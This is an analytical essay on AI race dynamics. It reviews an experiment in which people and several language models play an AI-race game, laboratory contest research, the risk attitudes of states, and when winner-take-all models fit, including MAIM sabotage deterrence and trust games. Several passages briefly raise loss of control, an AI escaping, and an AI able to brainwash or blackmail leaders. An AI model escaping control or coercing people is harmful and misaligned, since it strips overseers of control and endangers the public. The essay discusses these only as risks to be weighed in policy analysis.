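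The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, 44 per cent of them South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus up to £5 depending on the results. Before the race, everyone chose one of six coin tosses. The safest paid 28 units either way, and the riskiest paid 2 or 70. The average payoff rose from 28 to 36 across the five safest and was also 36 for the riskiest, so the choice showed how much risk a person would accept for more money.

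Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected the coin-toss choices to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

The researchers then added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The gap between this group and each of the others is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the comparison is imperfect because the new group played months later and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

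The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. In the clearest finding, players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect some pairs settling into riskier play than others.

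The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two full models and by about a fifth in the other, where the effect was not significant. The coefficients also imply that for players who had just played Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Position is hard to study in this game because the only way to get ahead is to play Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders have already taken more risks.

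Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the idea that competitors take more risks when they are close behind the leaders. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters, who announce each weight before they attempt it. The lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks.

### Why risk preference predicted so little

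Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that risk preference alone does not explain Unsafe choices, and that people responded mainly to their rivals, their position and their own first moves. Risk preference was measured by asking each person to choose one of six coin-toss gambles. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that going from the safest gamble to the riskiest would change a 58 per cent rate of Unsafe play to somewhere between 48 and 63 per cent, so a large increase is unlikely. But a single choice of gamble is a crude measure, and crude measures tend to hide real relationships.

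The structure of the game suggests another explanation. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate average earnings, in units, for players who never change their choice.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

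At each of the three risk levels, a player may face a Safe rival or an Unsafe one. A risk-neutral player and a risk-averse player with square-root utility should make the same choice in five of these six situations. For instance, both should play Unsafe against an Unsafe rival when the maximum risk is 60 per cent. They differ only when the risk is 90 per cent and the rival is Unsafe. The risk-neutral player then prefers a 10 per cent chance of 68 units to a certain 5.4, and the risk-averse player takes the 5.4. A player's expectation about the rival matters much more than risk attitude, because it changes the better choice at both of the higher risk levels.

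Real players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival who is always Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90. Both types of player should prefer this strategy, which earns about 99 units on average, to staying Safe, which earns 59. People who can choose how much of the maximum risk to take have less reason to care about the maximum, which may be why the 60 and 90 per cent groups behaved so similarly.

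### A setback that only the winner suffers

In this game, a loser keeps the money from each round no matter how reckless the winner was, so a player can sometimes earn more by losing. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns 16.6 units on average. A player who plays Unsafe from the start ties and earns an average of 6.8.

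If an AI disaster ruins everyone, a player can't avoid it by losing the race. Suppose the setback struck both players whenever it struck the winner. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, staying Safe throughout would then be worth about 0.5 units instead of 5.4, while playing Unsafe would still be worth 6.8. Sharing the danger would make playing Safe less attractive here, through the cancellation effect that Tan described.

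The players also have no stake in each other's precautions, so the experiment can't test whether fear of a shared disaster would lead them to hold back together. And a setback is hardly worse than losing, since a player who is always Safe and loses gets 5.4 units, compared with 0 after a setback and over 100 for a victory. Enmity in the game is therefore close to 1. A test of deterrence would need an outcome that the players dreaded much more than defeat. That is hard to create with stakes of a few pounds, and exposing players to a real threat of that kind would be unethical.

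*To regulate or not* reports that its zones stay the same if all the racers suffer the setback. This makes sense when the prize is nearly everything, because the loser has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. But if losers in a real race would still have their lives, they would have much more to lose, so the finding shouldn't be reassuring.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with the same prize, number of rounds and risk levels, each against a copy of itself. The paper calls them frontier models, though several are small, cheap versions.

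People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The AI models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe as the maximum risk changed. The last row shows what an evolutionary model of the experiment predicts when strategies that copy the rival compete with strategies that never change.

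| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these models show a change nearly as sudden as the one in the last row. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, was the most sensitive to risk. It played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it also played Safe at the middle level. If so, it chose the moves that gave its two copies the highest combined payoff, since they score slightly more by both playing Unsafe than by both playing Safe when the risk is 10 per cent, and much less when it is 60 or 90 per cent.

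A similar average can hide very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 per cent, was the closest to people's. Yet the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, and only 7 per cent in the one that predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some of this difference is expected when hundreds of different people are compared with repeated runs of one system, but a simulation with copies of one model would still miss most of the variety in a race between people.

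The models responded strongly to instructions about risk. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between the lowest and highest of the six levels of risk tolerance that the prompt gave the company's executive. Among people, the coin-toss choice had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). Pham and colleagues rightly warn against treating the two measures as the same thing, because the people revealed their own disposition before they played, while the models were following a description included in the prompt at every move.

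It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. A model with these weaknesses can produce a plausible series of moves without weighing any odds. The seven others may understand the game better, but we can't determine this from their choices alone.

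### How much people spend to win

Researchers have studied contests over money in the laboratory for much longer. In the standard experiment, each player buys chances to win a prize under the ratio rule with m = 1 and doesn't get back what they spent, even if they win. Millner and Pratt ran the first in 1989, with two players and a prize of $8. In equilibrium, risk-neutral players would spend $2 each, but the players in the experiment spent significantly more.

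*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) covers 30 experimental studies and reports significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent, and in some studies people lost money on average.

Mistaken guesses about the rival can't explain why players spend more than $2 in the $8 contest. A player who expects the other to spend $4 does best by spending about $1.66, and one who expects $1 does best by spending about $1.83. Confusion explains more. Sheremeta ran a contest with four players, a prize of 120 and an equilibrium of 22.5 per player. When players could spend up to 60, they spent 29.3 on average, and when they could spend up to 40, they spent 21.0. Choosing at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20. The larger budget also made players richer, which may have encouraged them to spend.

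Some people will also pay just to win. Sheremeta asked players to bid for a prize of zero, after explaining that they would have to pay and would receive nothing. More than 40 per cent of them bid anyway, and those who bid more for nothing also tended to bid more when there was money to win. A leader who enjoys winning for its own sake would have a higher enmity than the material stakes justify.

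Most of the usual utility functions for risk-averse players, including the square root, imply less spending than risk neutrality. People spend more than that on average, so risk aversion can't be the main influence on average spending. But it helps explain why some people spend more than others. In a second study, in 1991, Millner and Pratt found that less risk-averse people spent more, and Sheremeta counts attitudes to risk and to losses among the reasons players in identical positions behave differently.

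This result is compatible with the null result in the AI race game because the two games offer different choices. In a spending contest, a cautious player can keep their money for certain, and whatever they spend is gone whether or not they win. The race game has no such safe option, and in most situations the same move is better for both cautious and bold players.

Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, adds that weaker players usually spend less when they face a stronger rival, and that effort falls as one player pulls further ahead. A laggard in an AI race might likewise give up. It might also gamble, as the weightlifters did. Reducing effort and cutting precautions are different decisions, because extra effort costs money whether or not it succeeds, while cutting precautions saves money. Evidence that laggards get discouraged therefore doesn't show that they become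 careful.

### Measuring the attitudes of states

Nobody can ask a state to choose between six coin tosses. Political scientists have instead tried to infer its attitude from its foreign policy. Bueno de Mesquita (1985), in *The War Trap Revisited*, looked at alliances. He estimated how exposed each state was to attack with the allies it had, and how exposed it would have been with the safest and the least safe sets of alliances. Its score is

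(2 × actual exposure − highest − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

Bueno de Mesquita's risk score runs from −1, for a state that is as safe as its alliances could make it, to +1, for one that is as exposed as possible. He treated low-scoring states as risk-averse and high-scoring states as risk-seeking because he assumed that a state accepts exposure to pursue other aims.

But a state may be exposed because nobody wants to be its ally, or because it shares no interests with the powers that could protect it, and then the score would measure its circumstances. O'Neill (2001), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, raises a deeper problem. Risk aversion has to concern a quantity with a scale of its own, such as money, but security and influence have no agreed scale.

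Whether a state is risk-averse about power also depends on how we measure power. If its utility is the square root of its share of control, it is risk-averse over that share. But we could instead measure its influence by the square root of the share, perhaps because the first few percentage points bring most of the say in world affairs. Its utility is then linear in influence, so it is risk-neutral on that scale, even though its choices are the same.

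Other political scientists use prospect theory, which predicts that leaders take more risks when they see themselves as losing. *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (McDermott, 1998) applies the theory to American presidents. In April 1980, Jimmy Carter approved a dangerous mission to rescue the American hostages in Tehran, and it failed. McDermott argues that Carter saw himself as losing because the hostages were in their sixth month of captivity and his popularity was falling. During the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, Dwight Eisenhower was in a comfortable position and avoided the risk of backing Britain and France.

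*Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (Levy, 1997) sets out the difficulties with such accounts. A leader's reference point is hard to identify except by looking at the choice it is supposed to explain. The laboratory evidence comes from individuals facing simple gambles with known odds, while governments make decisions in groups and have to guess the odds. Carter may also simply have thought the mission had a good chance of success, or that waiting would be worse, in which case a risk-neutral president would have approved it too.

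The choice of reference point could determine what an analysis of an AI race concludes. As the earlier illustration showed, the same loss-averse racer has a much higher enmity if it already counts on victory than if it has accepted defeat. An analyst could therefore explain either caution or recklessness after the event by choosing the reference point to match.

### Why conduct does not reveal attitude

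Suppose a company or state rejects a reliable, even split of control and races instead, with a 60 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster. It values both defeat and disaster at 0. By the earlier share-or-gamble calculation, it must put the risk of disaster below 17 per cent if its utility is linear, and below 58 per cent if its utility is the square of control. An observer who sees only the decision to race can't tell a risk-neutral actor who thinks AI is fairly safe from a risk-seeker who thinks the race will probably end in disaster.

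With other beliefs, even a risk-averse actor would race, as these invented cases show.

| Utility of control | Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Chance that the rival honours the split | Races if the disaster risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 100% | 17% |
| Square | 60% | 100% | 58% |
| Square root | 60% | 100% | never |
| Square root | 90% | 100% | 21% |
| Square root | 60% | 50% | 41% |

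In the last two rows, the actor is overconfident or doesn't trust its rival, and it behaves as if it liked risk.

The reasons for restraint are just as ambiguous. A company might pause because it fears disaster, because a regulator or insurer is pressing it, or because it hopes its rivals will follow. It might also pause because it is too far ahead to gain from rushing, like the leader in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*.

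People who publicly call for caution about AI may still join or stay in the race. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies continued to build more powerful systems.

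In both the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, every racer prefers mutual restraint to mutual haste, so a racer in either game could sincerely call for a joint pause and then keep racing. A laggard that wanted time to catch up could do the same. Signing a letter calling for a pause therefore doesn't show which game the signatory thinks it is playing, let alone how risk-averse it is.

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that many combinations of preferences and beliefs can fit the same choices, and recommends asking people directly for their probabilities. In an AI race, this would mean asking the leaders of companies and states how likely they think they are to win, how likely a disaster is, and how far they trust their rivals to keep a bargain. Given those numbers, a leader's decision to race would limit the possible shapes of their utility function.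 For example, if a leader saw a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of disaster, trusted the rival completely, and thought defeat no better than disaster, then under linear utility racing would be worth 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) and an even split 0.5. A leader who gave those answers and still refused the split could not have linear utility.

However, leaders have reasons to slant their answers. A company raising money will want to sound confident of winning, and one lobbying for rules on its rivals may emphasise the danger. Private estimates made before a decision would be better evidence than interviews, but they usually become public only years later, if at all.

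## When a winner-take-all model fits the world

Even if every leader answered such questions honestly, a winner-take-all model might still describe the wrong contest. It assumes that

- the first to succeed can shut its rivals out
- its lead lasts long enough for it to do so
- no rival can sabotage its project or deter it from finishing
- each racer acts as a single agent
- the racers' probabilities rest on some evidence
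- one contest settles the matter.

Racers act on what they believe, so a winner-take-all model can correctly predict a race even if the prize doesn't exist. Karl Mueller makes a similar point about war in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. A state may attack first if it fears that its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no AI could provide that power. To advise the racers, however, we need to know whether the model's conditions actually hold.

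### Can the first success shut rivals out?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an AI race can be winner-take-all. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Such arguments usually assume that AI will speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

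Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires two things. The jump in military power has to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it succeeded. The AI also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the jump in AI capability will be large enough for the winner to dominate. Dominance may take a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine that some level of AI will dominate even the level just below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important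 weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could build them.

James Fearon, who posed the puzzle about costly wars, doubts in his chapter of the RAND collection that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation it could never test. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon doesn't think an AI-driven economic boom would change this.

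He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A contest function that depends only on capability would leave out this effect of how much each side cares.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

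The American nuclear monopoly began in 1945 and ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so being first isn't always enough to secure a lasting monopoly. Espionage helped the Soviet Union get key information even from the Manhattan Project. But atomic bombs could not design better bombs, so this history is a poor guide to a technology that might speed up its own development.

If the loser would keep some control, a modeller can give it a share of the prize, as in the earlier examples. If the first success would change little, a model in which racers share profits or earn them over time is a better starting point than a winner-take-all model.

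### How long do leads last?

AI models currently hold the lead only briefly. The research institute Epoch AI combines many measures of AI performance into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that leading models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. A company may stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because another of its models can take over the lead. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 directly follows OpenAI's o1-mini.

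Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points would take about seven months at that pace, and the lag therefore depends on how we measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

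These figures don't settle how long a lead would last if AI did most AI research, and a lead that means little now could then be very large. Suppose one lab is four months ahead and its rival follows the same path. If research became ten times as fast for both, the rival would still be four months behind, but the leader would have made 40 months' worth of progress, at today's pace, that its rival had not.

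There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it is hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, however, finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas we might expect a runaway process to bend the line upwards. But AI assistance could be compensating for increasingly hard research problems, and test scores need not rise in proportion to research ability.

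The leader also has to turn its progress into power before the lead disappears. If a decisive weapon took two years to build, a four-month lead would be too short, no matter how much research the lab could do in that time. Rivals might also catch up by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a competitor can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means protection against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the stolen model.

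Today's short leads also come from an industry where companies sell access to their models and staff move between firms. A secret government project might be harder to copy.

### Would a rival let the leader finish?

In the earlier models, a laggard could cut its precautions, gamble or give up. A real laggard could also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using this threat to prevent a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, states would respond to any attempt to build superintelligence with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and with missile strikes as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by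 analogy with mutual assured destruction.

An invented example shows what the threat needs in order to work. Suppose that victory is worth 1, the status quo 0.5, and defeat, disaster or nuclear war 0. A state that races has a 70 per cent chance of winning and a safety level of 0.85, so racing is worth about 0.60 if nobody interferes. Now suppose its rival has a 40 per cent chance of sabotaging the project and restoring the status quo. Racing is then worth

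0.6 × 0.595 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

which is still better than 0.5. Sabotage that only returns this state to where it started can never deter it, however often it succeeds. If the race also brings a probability w of nuclear war, the first term becomes (0.6 − w) × 0.595, and the state holds back once w is above about 10 per cent. It might also hold back if a ruined project were very expensive.

The proposal therefore depends partly on weak security, a danger that its critics want to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training an advanced AI there. They add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. Deterrence would also work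 only if all the main states understood and believed the threat. It would probably be temporary, because as algorithms and chips improve, dangerous projects may no longer need large data centres that a rival could find and attack.

Deterrence would give researchers more time to solve AI safety problems, but states might also train AIs to seek power over their rivals, which could make the AIs themselves more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study and leave open whether it would reduce the overall risk.

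States may also be less willing to attack than the proposal requires. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders could dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion.

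In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more defensive approach, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, coming second would be less frightening, which would lower enmity and reduce the temptation to attack the leader.

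When rivals can hurt the leader before it finishes, a bargaining model fits better than a race model. Each side's ability to do damage then limits what the other can demand.

### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that the same assumptions that motivate a race also make it extremely dangerous.

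The first danger is war. If China can steal American research, the United States can't get far ahead, but if China can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that it left no time for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly went to war.

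The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army would be a terrible threat if it escaped. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the AI.

This creates a problem for models that treat the size of the prize and the safety of the AI as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the first AI brings total control but has only a 50 per cent chance of being safe. With slow progress, it brings only a small advantage but has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A modeller who multiplied the average chance of safety, 70 per cent, by the 50 per cent chance of total control would give the winner a 35 per cent chance of safe, total control, when the correct figure is 25 per cent.

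Even a safe victory could be dangerous for the winning country, because the few people who control the AI would gain power over their fellow citizens as well as foreign rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the race is a trust game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

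10p > 2p + (1 − p)

or when p is above 1/9. A state would need only a little trust in its rival, and inspections could be far from perfect.

This result depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. If a state wanted to dominate others and valued a lone victory at 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever its rival did.

Aschenbrenner argued, as Rendall and colleagues explain, that a country with a healthy lead could address the danger of losing control by using part of that lead to work on safety and then negotiating an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Similarly, in the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without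 unacceptable losses, and that American leaders would choose to use their lead for safety.

Researchers also disagree about whether inspections could work at all. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres. They acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

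### Is winning worth the risk?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the value of the prize. They take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain.

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, which may restore the case for racing. One objection is that the winner gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes this less likely.

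With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, although the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Both choices give 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. If neither side can influence the other, racing therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever there is any chance that the rival will race. The paper mentions that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, and a low enough payoff for mutual racing would reverse this result.

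Their practical argument for restraint is that a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has an 80 per cent chance of racing if we race and a 40 per cent chance if we hold back. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. But if the rival had a 60 per cent chance of racing whatever we did, racing would be worth 1.8 and holding back 1.2.

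Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China and the United States are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and note that the United States has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

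### Who is making the decision?

Expected utility theory requires a racer to rank the outcomes consistently, but a group may be unable to do this. Suppose three officials have equal votes. One ranks racing first, a treaty second and a unilateral pause third. Another prefers the treaty, then the pause, then racing. The third prefers the pause, then racing, then the treaty. A majority then prefers racing to the treaty, the treaty to the pause, and the pause to racing. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, and the group's decision may depend on which options it votes on first.

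Disagreements of this kind appeared in crisis exercises at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and a leading American company later claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants most worried about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

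A government may not care much which of its companies wins, but the companies care a great deal. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information race with two companies and μ = 1, companies with an enmity of 0.9 each choose a safety level of about 0.56. If they shared a government's enmity of, say, 0.1, they would take full precautions. Companies can also influence how a government sees its rivals. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry.

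If these internal differences affect a country's choice, the modeller needs to describe the bargaining inside each country before treating the countries as players.

### What if nobody knows the odds?

Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the chance that a disarming nuclear strike would succeed, because it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. If an attack has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the attack has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding. If each works 99.99 per cent of the time, the chance is 90 per cent. A tiny error in estimating the reliability of each step can therefore change the conclusion.

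Estimates of the risk of disaster have similar problems, and small differences in them can reverse a decision. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as loss of control. A state concerned only with survival would build. But if its experts' estimates of the risk of losing control ranged from 5 to 30 per cent, some would support building and others would oppose it.

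In such cases, a modeller can use a range of probabilities and report the probability at which the decision changes, which here is 20 per cent. A state that planned for the worst case would hold back, because 30 per cent is above that threshold. The experts may still disagree, but the range shows which estimate they need to discuss.

### Is the race ever over?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first safe AGI would not end the danger. A later, more powerful system might escape control, or a hostile group might gain access to one. The winner would also have to avoid using its own AI in ways that could cause a catastrophe.

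Racers who expect to meet again can punish each other for breaking an agreement. This example treats the original payoffs as exact (3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 4 for racing alone) and assumes that each round is followed by another with probability c. Both sides promise to hold back until one of them races, and then to race for ever. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − c) and breaking it is worth 4 + 2c/(1 − c), so keeping it is at least as good when c is 50 per cent or more. A prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't always lead to racing if the game is likely to continue.

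Models of repeated play suit contests in which the loser of one round can compete in the next, because the threat of punishment works only if the rival survives to carry it out. A company that releases a better product can expect its competitors to respond, but a state that gained total control would face no retaliation.

### A commercial race and a race between states

We can now apply the conditions to companies selling AI services and to states competing for superintelligence.

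| Condition | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| The first success shuts rivals out | No | Disputed |
| The lead lasts long enough | Usually weeks or months | Unknown under rapid self-improvement |
| No rival can sabotage or deter the leader | Mostly, though copying is possible | No |
| Each racer acts as one agent | Roughly | Often not |
| The probabilities rest on evidence | For sales, but hardly for disaster | Very little |
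| One contest settles the matter | No | Only if the winner gains lasting control |

The commercial race fits the winner-take-all model poorly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that because leads are small, companies struggle to keep a market advantage and have to keep improving their AI models or offer better services. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic over $65 billion in annual revenue. A better model of this race would have companies earning profits over time and the lead changing hands repeatedly.

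Whether the winner takes all can make a very large difference to how much risk is worth taking. Suppose two companies compete for ten years, or 520 weeks, in a market that yields one unit of profit a week. The leader gets 70 per cent of it and the other company gets 30 per cent. They expect to lead equally often, so each expects 260 units. A hasty release would put one company ahead for seven weeks in which it would otherwise have been behind, earning it an extra 2.8 units. If the release might also cause a disaster that ended all profits, it would be worthwhile only if that risk were below about 1.1 per cent. If the same release guaranteed the company all 520 units unless there was a disaster, it would be worthwhile at any risk below 50 per cent.

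Earning profits throughout a race doesn't make it safe, as Fudenberg and Koh showed in their study of firms. Company leaders may also believe they are competing for superintelligence as well as sales, which would make their race more like the one between states.

For states, winner-take-all is one of several possible outcomes. Suppose that the first superintelligence gives the winner either full control or 60 per cent of it, with the other 40 per cent going to the loser. If utility is linear in control and disaster is worth 0, we can calculate enmity from the expected shares. The next table shows this enmity and the probability of disaster for two teams in the no-information race when μ = 1.

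| Chance that the first success brings full control | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.53 | 6% |
| 0% | 0.33 | 0% |

Evidence that lowered both states' estimates of the chance of a decisive advantage from 50 to 20 per cent would make this race much safer, even if the technology stayed the same. Exaggerated claims about the prize would make it more dangerous. A fuller model would let the states bargain and threaten each other's projects, and would use ranges for the probabilities. Katzke and Futerman argue that very fast progress would both give the first state to succeed full control and make its AI less likely to be safe. If they are right, the model would also need to link the two.
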